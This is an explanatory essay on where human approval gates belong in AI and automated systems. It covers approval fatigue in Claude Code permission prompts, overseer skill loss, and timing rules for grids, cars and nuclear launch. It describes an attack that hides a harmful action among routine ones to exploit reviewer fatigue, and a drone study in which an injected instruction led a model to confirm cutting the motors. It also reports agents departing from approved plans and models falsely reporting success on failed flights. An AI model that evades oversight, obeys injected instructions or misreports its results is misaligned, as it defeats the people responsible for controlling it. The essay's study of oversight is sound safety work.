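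### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest test of this effect in AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual mode the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

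Most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous requests requires a test with requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such a test.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

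The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and performed equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other two figures in the table follow from these.

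| | Check stopped it | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed the commands that the check let through, they would have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous ones it missed, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only the few requests that the check flagged as doubtful might do better, because each tester's dangerous command came among many routine ones.

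Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and about 870 would still have approved it. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have recognised the danger. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been mostly those who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the decline.

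### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than many that cause real accidents. The 13.6 percent is therefore not a good estimate of the catch rate in daily work. It does show that a prompt can usually fail even when it appears at the right moment to someone with the relevant skills.

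Anthropic sells the product and benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The best figure for false alarms is in Anthropic's earlier article, which reports that the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. In the same evaluation, the check missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

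Some of those 52 actions entered the evaluation because an employee had refused them, so people working on real projects do stop some dangerous commands, but nobody knows how many other dangerous commands they approved.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The two groups may have involved different tasks, and if users kept manual approval for the riskiest ones, auto mode would look safer than it is.

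Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. However, he noted that the check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation depends on. In its earlier article, the company concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. This advice fits the test results if people can review a few important decisions carefully but cannot keep that up for hundreds of small ones.

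By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62 percent had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Adding prompts may therefore reduce the number of actions people review, because those who find the prompts tiresome turn them off.

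### Habituation to warnings and alarms

People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have studied it for decades. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and others found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct because the alert did not matter for that patient, so a high override rate is not by itself evidence of inattention, and the same is true of a high approval rate for prompts.

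A 2017 study by Ancker and others separated some of the reasons primary-care clinicians stop responding to alerts. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician about 30 percent less likely to accept one, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. The passage of months alone did not make clinicians less responsive to a new alert. If permission prompts work the same way, reducing their number and repetition should help more than redesigning them once people grow used to them.

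People also miss more dangers when dangers are rare. In laboratory searches for objects in simulated baggage, people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who has learned that nearly every image is harmless stops looking sooner. In ordinary software work, probably far fewer than one command in a hundred is dangerous.

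Process plants have set limits on how often alarms should interrupt an operator. In 1994, before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Under the British alarm guide EEMUA 191, an average of one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day under manual approval. Two hundred in eight hours would be one every 2.4 minutes, about four times the acceptable alarm rate, although a typical alarm requires more work than a typical approval prompt.

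Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how a tiring reviewer changes the value of asking for more approvals. In the simulation, an automated guard scored 125 proposed actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews was

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer caught every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let 42 percent through, even though the guard approved some dangerous ones itself.

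Turan says that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and the simulation used no human data. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, far more than in normal use. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, given that Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent early in a session.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. With 50 routine actions, Turan's tired reviewer approved the harmful one 40 percent of the time when the guard referred 88 percent of the routine actions for review, but never when it referred 26 percent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

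### Reported approvals of military targets in 20 seconds

The most serious allegation of reflexive approval concerns Israeli air strikes in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as an AI program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He said he checked only that the target was a man and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

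The officers said the military checked a sample of several hundred Lavender identifications, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then authorised use of the program's lists. A check that the target was male could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly identified as a militant, however long the check took.

The number of targets does not explain such short reviews. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take 17 minutes, but an officer with no other duties could have spent more than nine minutes on each in an eight-hour day. The officers described constant pressure from above for more targets and a procedure that required no further checks. If their account is right, the deliberate decision was to accept a list with a known error rate, and the individual approvals were a formality.

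The Israeli military denies the account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not an AI system that identifies militants. The military says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It gives no figure for how long an examination takes, and a written requirement does not establish what officers did in practice.

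The 20-second figure also has weaker support than some later accounts imply. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers", but the original investigation attributes it to only one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

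### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Fatigue wears off with rest, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents also do lasting damage to the people who supervise them. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and blame the way developers design and deploy agents.

The user of an agent is trying to finish a task and is also expected to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. To do that properly, the user has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, tool use and past actions, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. For example, experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

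The second part of the argument is that a developer who hands most of the work to an agent gets less practice, and so becomes less able to recognise when the agent has done it badly. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators of highly automated systems lose the skills they need for the rare occasions when the automation fails. New workers may never acquire those skills.

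Mitchell and colleagues then describe how training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, they will reward whatever gets approved. A tired user approves confident summaries and simple, easy-to-skim plans, so later versions of the agent may produce more of them and give users even less reason to look closely.

Evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue, but it measured single sessions, so it can't show whether skills decline over months. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss on research into earlier automation, early studies of people using AI, and developers' own reports. They present the training loop as a possibility, and no one has yet shown it happening with approval prompts.

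One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does cite some evidence of adaptation: Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users have in effect replaced a consent gate with a veto, though it is unknown whether they interrupt at the right moments.

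Mitchell and colleagues recommend measuring the reviewer's attention directly. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them, essentially as Anthropic did with its dangerous prompt. A reviewer who misses one can take a break, change tasks or retrain. Managers can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Both methods involve monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

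### Fewer, larger decisions

Their other main remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. They suggest letting the agent take a defined set of actions without approval, having software check whatever needs no human judgement, and grouping related actions into one review.

Grouping related actions saves time because the reviewer has to understand the situation only once per group. Suppose a careful review takes 90 seconds, with 70 spent working out what the agent is trying to do and 20 spent on the action itself. Reviewing 60 actions separately takes 90 minutes, so a reviewer who receives 60 requests an hour can't keep up. Reviewing them in six groups of ten takes 270 seconds per group, or 27 minutes in total. The saving disappears if the actions in each group are unrelated.

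People seem to treat larger decisions differently, based on Anthropic's usage figures. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Users can compare a plan's purpose with what they wanted, whereas a prompt often shows a single command whose purpose depends on the steps around it.

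A higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch more danger in them. Users may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they prefer another approach, and they may reject fewer individual prompts because fewer of them contain anything to object to. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Anthropic's test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Small approvals can also hide the combined effect of the steps, even from an operator who considers each one carefully. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* observes that an approval record might show 47 green lights and nothing about where they lead. In the tank plant, an operator could sensibly approve opening one valve, closing another and starting a pump without seeing that the three together would empty the reserve through the split pipe. A plan that listed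 all three would at least make that error visible.

Approving a plan protects people only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, which leaves them exposed when it does something else. Reviewing a finished batch of work lets the reviewer see what the agent actually did, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible. Larger decisions are also further apart, so the reviewer is out of the loop for longer before each one.

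People may also defer on large decisions without noticing. In a randomised trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experts in causal analysis a data set and an AI coding agent, and asked them to recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four important choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin flip for each choice determined which option the agent would favour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code.

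The experts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The experts' recommendations still depended heavily on the agent's four earlier preferences, which were enough to predict 82 percent of them. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. Even a reviewer who thinks carefully about the last and largest decision may therefore be relying on premises that the agent helped set earlier.

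Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in the way that approving a dangerous command is. But more than half of the experts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An organisation would therefore have learned little by asking these reviewers whether they had made up their own minds.

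## Where should the gate go, and how can a design make time for it?

People who approve hundreds of small requests catch few of the dangerous ones, so a designer has to choose which actions will wait for a person's approval. The first constraint on that choice is how much time a person would have to decide.

### A procedure for placing a gate

The designer takes each action in turn:

1. Estimate how long the system can go without the action before it suffers harm that nobody can undo. Use an early estimate, because the deadline is itself uncertain.
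2. Subtract the delay before the alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. The remainder is the time available.
3. Compare it with a slow-end human time, such as the 95th percentile, for the hardest fault the gate has to cover and an approver who was busy with something else.
4. If the time available is shorter, automate the action or redesign the system to allow more time. If it is longer, use a consent gate where a wrong action would do more harm than a missing one, and a veto window where a missing action would do more.
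5. Set the timeout default to the outcome that does the least harm, which is a safe state if the system has one.
6. Add up the requests that all the gates will send to the same person, and compare the total with what that person can review.

Some wrong actions take time to do harm. Opening a valve may do no damage for ten minutes, during which someone can close it, whereas erasing a database does damage at once. If an action stays reversible for longer than a slow reviewer needs to check it, it can start immediately, while the review is under way.

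The last step can require changes to the earlier ones. Ten gates may each allow 20 minutes, but if one fault triggers all ten and each review takes 5 minutes, the last request will wait 45 minutes before anyone looks at it. The designer then has to group the requests or remove some of the gates.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by what happens without the person. By that test, an approval requirement (which they call a "gate") differs in kind from a veto window (a "switch"), so the choice between them involves more than the degree of automation.

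An approval also needs an expiry time. In *LAVQA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied self-driving cars that stop and ask a remote operator for advice. If the car asks whether a gap in traffic is big enough for a left turn, the gap may be big enough when the operator sees the picture but too small by the time the reply arrives. Their system shows the operator how the risk of collision grows with delay, and the car rejects outdated commands. In simulation, this cut collisions by a factor of more than eight compared with a system that ignored delay. The researchers also simulated the operators' delays, so the result does not show how well real operators would use the display.

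### An AI that helps run a power grid

Suppose an electricity company has an AI system that monitors its network and proposes actions. The times below are illustrative.

| Action | Time until serious harm | Slow-end human time | Arrangement | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulted line | A fraction of a second | Many seconds | Automatic | Not applicable |
| Shift generation to relieve an overload | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | Veto window of 15 minutes | The shift goes ahead |
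| Cut off customers to relieve the same overload | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | Consent gate until the last safe moment | Relays cut off a group chosen in advance |
| Re-energize a section after an outage | Hours | 1 hour | Consent gate | The section stays off |

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can wreck equipment and knock generators out of step with one another. A protective relay detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. The quickest average takeover in the driving experiments took seven times as long. Automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too far, works on a similar timescale. People make their decisions for both systems months earlier, when they choose the settings. The AI could propose new settings, and an engineer could spend a week checking them.

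### Keeping deadlines away from the language model

Disconnecting the line is also too urgent for a language model. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly small drones but gave them no function with a deadline. The median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and there was no upper limit on how long a turn could take. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable by itself, making adjustments hundreds of times a second. The software between the model and the autopilot checked each command in about a tenth of a millisecond.

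The models were poor at timing even when speed did not matter. They were asked to hover for about ten seconds and came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 simulated flights.

On the real aircraft, a safety pilot held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot, so it would work even if the model or its software had failed. The model could also request an emergency stop, but Ramos Silva and Burke call this the weakest stop in the system and do not rely on it for safety. They tested the kill switch on two aircraft inside netted cages. These tests show that the switch can work, but not how often it would fail.

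Their simulations also show why the approver should be separate from whatever proposes the action. Before cutting the motors, the software sent an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code to the model, not to a person. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors in the model's input, Grok 4.20, with reasoning turned off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, always with the simulated aircraft on the ground. A boundary that the model could not change blocked every forbidden flight command in the 62 trials in which a model issued one.

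### Relieving an overload

In the grid example, the line can carry the excess power for 30 minutes. The alarm takes 1 minute and the power stations need 8 to change their output, which leaves 21 minutes for a decision. A 15-minute veto window is longer than the slow-end decision time of 12 minutes, so the operator can work out what is wrong before the window closes. The Patriot crews had only a few seconds, which was too short for that. If the operator does nothing, the shift in output starts at minute 16 and takes effect at minute 24, with 6 minutes to spare.

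A veto suits shifting generation because the shift mainly costs money and the company can reverse it. Cutting off customers can do lasting harm, for example to someone who depends on medical equipment at home, so a person should approve it first if there is time. Cutting off customers also takes effect faster than shifting generation. If it takes 1 minute, an operator who vetoes the shift at minute 15 can look for another remedy until minute 29 and still have time to cut off customers before the relays act.

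North American grid operators already work to a similar time limit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules, calls a limit an "Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit" if violating it could lead to a widespread blackout. Each one has a maximum violation time, $T_v$, which NERC's definition caps at 30 minutes. NERC's *Transmission Operations* forbids operators to stay outside the limit for longer than its $T_v$. The 30-minute rule for nuclear plants bars a design from relying on people in the first half hour, whereas the grid rule requires people and machines together to have solved the problem by the end of it.

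NERC also requires an assessment of the network's condition at least every 30 minutes. If a danger arose just after one assessment and nothing else revealed it, a 30-minute $T_v$ could run out before the next. This should be uncommon, because operators have to monitor the network between assessments. But an AI that repeated the assessment every minute could save up to 29 minutes without anyone having to decide faster.

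### The blackout of September 2011

A real overload can leave far less time than the example does. On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating some equipment, and a 500-kilovolt line shut down. Its power flowed onto smaller lines and immediately overloaded two transformers in California's Coachella Valley. The first tripped about 37 seconds later. FERC/NERC (2012), the official report, describes an 11-minute disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers without power.

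NYSRC's *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), from New York's reliability council, says that 44 minutes before the line failed, software used by the transformers' owner had already shown that losing one transformer would overload the other beyond its trip point. The operator was not monitoring that analysis.

A gate on the emergency response would not have worked, because 37 seconds is too short to diagnose the problem and reroute the power. A gate on a preventive action, such as reducing the load on the transformers, could have worked. The preventive action might still not have prevented the blackout, because the software had warned about losing a transformer and the first failure was a line. Nobody could have known that they had 44 minutes. The designer therefore has to set a deadline for a preventive action without knowing when the next failure will come, as the 30-minute grid rule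 does.

### Re-energizing after an outage

Restoring power is the best candidate for a consent gate. A repair crew can work safely on a disconnected line, but reconnecting it too early could kill them. Reconnecting too many customers at once can also bring down the part of the network that operators have just restored. If nobody answers the AI's request, the section should stay off and the system should call a second approver.

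An outage does more harm the longer it lasts. In the 2011 Southwest blackout, some customers had no power for up to 12 hours. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that water and sewage pumping stations lost power and that sewage spills closed beaches. The operator of a hospital's backup generator can calculate when its fuel will run out, and power to the hospital's section should be restored by then.

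Restoration involves many switching operations, so the operator should review them in groups, one for each section. Each group would still need a fresh check before it starts, because a repair crew may have arrived since the approval.

### Larger buffers

When an action fails the timing test, the designer can try to increase the time available. The larger tank in the nuclear section added time by storing more water. Grid operators can add time by keeping spare capacity on the lines, or batteries to replace missing generation. A 50-megawatt-hour battery can cover a 100-megawatt shortfall for half an hour if it can discharge at that rate.

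Not every buffer can be made large enough for a person. The heavy rotating parts of generators store energy that slows a fall in frequency when a power station fails. If nothing else responds, the time before the frequency falls by $\Delta f$ is roughly

$$t = \frac{2H\,\Delta f}{f_0\,s}$$

where $H$ is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full output, $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $s$ is the share of generation lost. With $H = 4$ seconds, a normal frequency of 60 hertz and a 5 percent loss, the frequency falls by half a hertz in about 1.3 seconds. Doubling the stored energy gives 2.7 seconds, which helps automatic equipment but not an operator. A ten-minute decision would require about 450 times as much stored energy.

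### Stopping automatically and asking before restarting

A system with a safe state can enter it without approval and require a person's approval to leave it. Many overhead power lines work this way. After a fault, the breaker opens, then reconnects the line automatically once or twice, because lightning often causes faults that clear by themselves. If the fault persists, the breaker stays open until an operator intervenes.

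*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends the same pattern for robots. Automatic protection handles fast hazards such as collisions, and people make the decisions that allow enough time, including how to recover. The robot resumes only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed its authority to act. The survey also recommends a limit on repeated automatic recovery attempts, since each one can add wear or delay. When the robot hands control to a person, the display should show the time remaining.

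A design should not block or delay commands that bring the system to a safe state. In the drone study, the model could command the drone to land or return to its launch point without a confirmation code, and with no limit on how often. When the drone's position data were out of date, the software refused commands that would start the drone moving but still allowed those that would bring it home.

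### Slower and staged execution

Slowing an action gives a person longer to stop it. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested language models on safety rules for a humanoid robot. One rule cut the robot's speed to 30 percent when a person was within a metre, and another stopped the robot when a person was within half a metre. At 30 percent speed, the robot takes more than three times as long to cover the distance between those two limits.

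Splitting an action into stages limits how much damage a mistake can do before someone notices. The company could install the AI's new relay settings at one substation, watch them for a month, and then approve the rest. The check after each stage should use measurements that the AI does not control. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models reported success in 62 of 124 failed flights, sometimes because the software had returned "success" when it had only accepted a command.

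Stages also take time, so they don't suit every emergency. Relieving the company's overload in four 5-minute steps would take 20 of the 30 minutes. After the 1-minute alarm delay, only 9 minutes would remain for the operator's decision, 3 fewer than a slow operator needs. Staging works better when the danger comes from acting too soon, as in restoring power.

### Earlier warning

An earlier alarm adds decision time and needs little extra equipment. If the load on a line is rising by 1 percentage point a minute, an alarm at 90 percent of the limit gives 10 minutes more than one at 100 percent.

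An earlier alarm produces more false alarms. If only one in five loads that reach 90 percent goes on to reach the limit, four out of five alarms will require no action, and operators may learn to ignore them. The designer can reserve the early alarm for when the load is rising quickly, or use it to prepare information without asking for a decision. Someone also has to be responsible for seeing the alarm, as the 2011 warning shows.

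### Approving limits in advance

Pre-authorization moves deliberation to a time without a deadline. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" oversight. Their example is a car's emergency brakes, which act too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust their sensitivity beforehand within the legal range. The overseer judges whether the limits on all decisions are tight enough, rather than judging each decision.

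Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as oversight only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Limits that nobody can revise are part of the design. Baum and Laux suggest that this anticipatory oversight may still work for AI agents that act too fast for people to supervise each action. That is plausible, but their paper is a classification and does not test whether people set good limits.

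On the grid, the company could let the AI shift up to 20 megawatts at a time without human approval, as long as no line exceeds 90 percent of its limit. The company would also need to cap the hourly total, because ten shifts of 20 megawatts can do as much damage as one of 200. The permission should expire on a fixed date, or as soon as the network changes in a way the engineers did not study.

Ordinary software should enforce such limits wherever it can measure them. Bajrami and colleagues put their rules in the models' instructions and ran sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no violations, but GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. These were small models and newer ones may do better, but comparing a distance with half a metre does not require a language model's judgement. Bajrami and colleagues would use the model for rules that are hard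 to measure, such as never handing someone a tool blade first. They also count needless refusals as failures, because a robot that refuses every movement is useless.

People affected by a pre-authorized action need to know about it. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012) reports that automatic load shedding and a separation scheme known as "Safety Net" both operated during the 2011 blackout. NYSRC notes that the regional coordinator and California's grid operator had been unaware of an automatic scheme for separating San Diego's network from its neighbour's. They therefore could not plan for it. NERC's current standard requires transmission operators to monitor the status of such schemes, including relevant ones outside their own areas.

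### When is a gate worth its cost?

A gate that passes the timing test may still cost more than it saves. For each proposed action, its expected value is

$$V = p\,c\,L - (1-p)\,f\,B - D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the proposal is harmful, $c$ is the catch rate and $L$ is the loss that a catch avoids. The reviewer wrongly refuses a share $f$ of good proposals, each of which would have brought a benefit $B$. $D$ is the average loss from reviewing and waiting.

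Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $1 million. The reviewer wrongly refuses 2 percent of good proposals, each worth $5,000, and each review costs $300 in delay. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful proposals, the gate avoids an average loss of $800 per proposal and costs about $400, for a net gain of about $400. At a catch rate of 15 percent, it avoids only $150 and loses about $250 per proposal. The catch rate measured for permission prompts in Claude Code was slightly below 15 percent.

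The gate breaks even at a catch rate of

$$c^* = \frac{(1-p)\,f\,B + D}{p\,L}$$

which is 40 percent in this example. If only one proposal in 10,000 were harmful, $c^*$ would be about 400 percent, so not even a perfect reviewer would justify the cost.

Sending fewer proposals to the reviewer can change the answer. Suppose an automatic check selects the riskiest 10 percent, and these include 90 percent of the harmful ones. The chance that a reviewed proposal is harmful rises to 0.9 percent, and the break-even catch rate falls to about 4.4 percent. At an 80 percent catch rate, the gate is worth about $680 for each original proposal, compared with $400 when the reviewer sees everything. The harmful proposals that the check misses go through, but the company avoids 90 percent of the delay and wrongful refusals. The calculation leaves out the cost of the check.

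Giving the reviewer more time is worthwhile only up to a point. Raising the catch rate from 80 to 100 percent would save another $200 per proposal, so a second review that cost another $300 would not be justified.

The cost of late decisions also belongs in $D$. If 1 percent of approvals arrive too late and each late one costs $50,000, they add an average of $500 per proposal. The gate with the 80 percent catch rate then loses $100 per proposal instead of gaining $400. A safe state could restore most of that value by making late decisions cheap.

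The formula's least reliable input is usually $p$, because a company may have seen no harmful proposals and an attacker can increase their number at will. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the company or kill many people. In those cases, the formula is better for comparing designs than for deciding that an action needs no gate. The company would also need the catch rate for the most damaging proposals, which may be lower than the average if those proposals are harder to recognise.

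### Nuclear launch under warning of attack

The hardest case is a president's decision whether to launch nuclear missiles before an apparent attack arrives. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Officers need part of that time to detect and assess the attack and reach the president, and crews need part of it to receive an order and launch. According to published estimates, the president usually has less than ten minutes left to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

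This gate would fail the procedure, because the average Halden crew needed ten minutes to diagnose a simple fault it had trained for. But automating the launch would remove the only check on a false warning, and governments widely reject such automation. The United States committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a person in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that people should control such decisions.

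False warnings are a real problem. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the warning false within several minutes. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board.

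On 3 June 1980 the warning displays again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors and found no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that reportedly cost 46 cents.

In each case the officers had independent sensors to consult, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. The early steps were also reversible, since aircraft can land and crews can shut down engines. But three successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even with a 63 percent chance of failure each time, three successes in a row would occur about one time in 20.

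Several proposals would remove the deadline for the president's decision. A president could adopt a policy of waiting for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack instead of launching on warning alone. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, has proposed retiring the land-based missiles, which create the pressure to launch early because they are vulnerable in their fixed silos. The country would then rely on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea, and on bombers, which can turn back. Another proposal, de-alerting, would physically change the missiles so that launching them took hours or days.

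Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the option to launch quickly helps prevent an attack. An enemy gains little by striking silos it expects to be empty when its warheads arrive, but it might be tempted to strike if it knew the president would wait. Defenders add that about 400 silos force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, whereas a country without silos would have only a few bomber and submarine bases to defend. They also argue that de-alerting could lead each side to rush to ready its missiles before the other in a crisis, and that a president who has the option to launch quickly does not have to use it.

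The risk of a race to put missiles back on alert is a serious objection to de-alerting, but not to a policy of waiting, which leaves the missiles ready. The argument that waiting invites attack is weaker while submarines can retaliate, because destroying every silo would not protect the attacker. It is stronger if a first strike could also kill the president and his successors or cut their communications with the submarines. Protecting these leaders and their communications would therefore make waiting safer.

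## Do rules on AI and automated systems give the human enough time?

Most rules on AI and automated systems require that a person be able to intervene, but few say how much time that person must have. The United Nations rule for self-steering cars requires at least ten seconds. The EU's AI Act, US policy on autonomous weapons and an international guide to AI in industrial plants give no figure. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have argued since the 1970s over how many minutes a person should have.

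### Ten seconds to take over a car

The rule for cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates opposing traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

When the system can no longer handle the driving, it issues a "transition demand", a signal to take over that combines a light with a sound or vibration. At the same time, the car must switch off any film or game on its own screens. The warning must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. The driver can take over at any point while it slows.

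At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Under the regulation, the car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and at that rate stopping takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. An inattentive driver therefore has about 19 seconds before the car stops, or about 14 seconds if it was travelling at 60 km/h.

Drivers who had been reading took a median of about 6 seconds to take over in an unhurried simulator test. If their times were lognormally distributed with a log standard deviation of 0.6, about a fifth of them would still not have taken over after 10 seconds, but only about 3 percent after 19 seconds. The slow stop therefore gives many late drivers enough extra time to take over, and the car can stop without the rest.

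The ten seconds run from the takeover demand to the start of braking, and the driver may have less time before reaching a hazard. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected hazard, such as a load fallen from a lorry, the demand comes when the car detects it. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself and may delay handing over until the danger has passed.

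The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is there to respond. At least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they have not, the car gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, issues the transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go undetected for 30 seconds and travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

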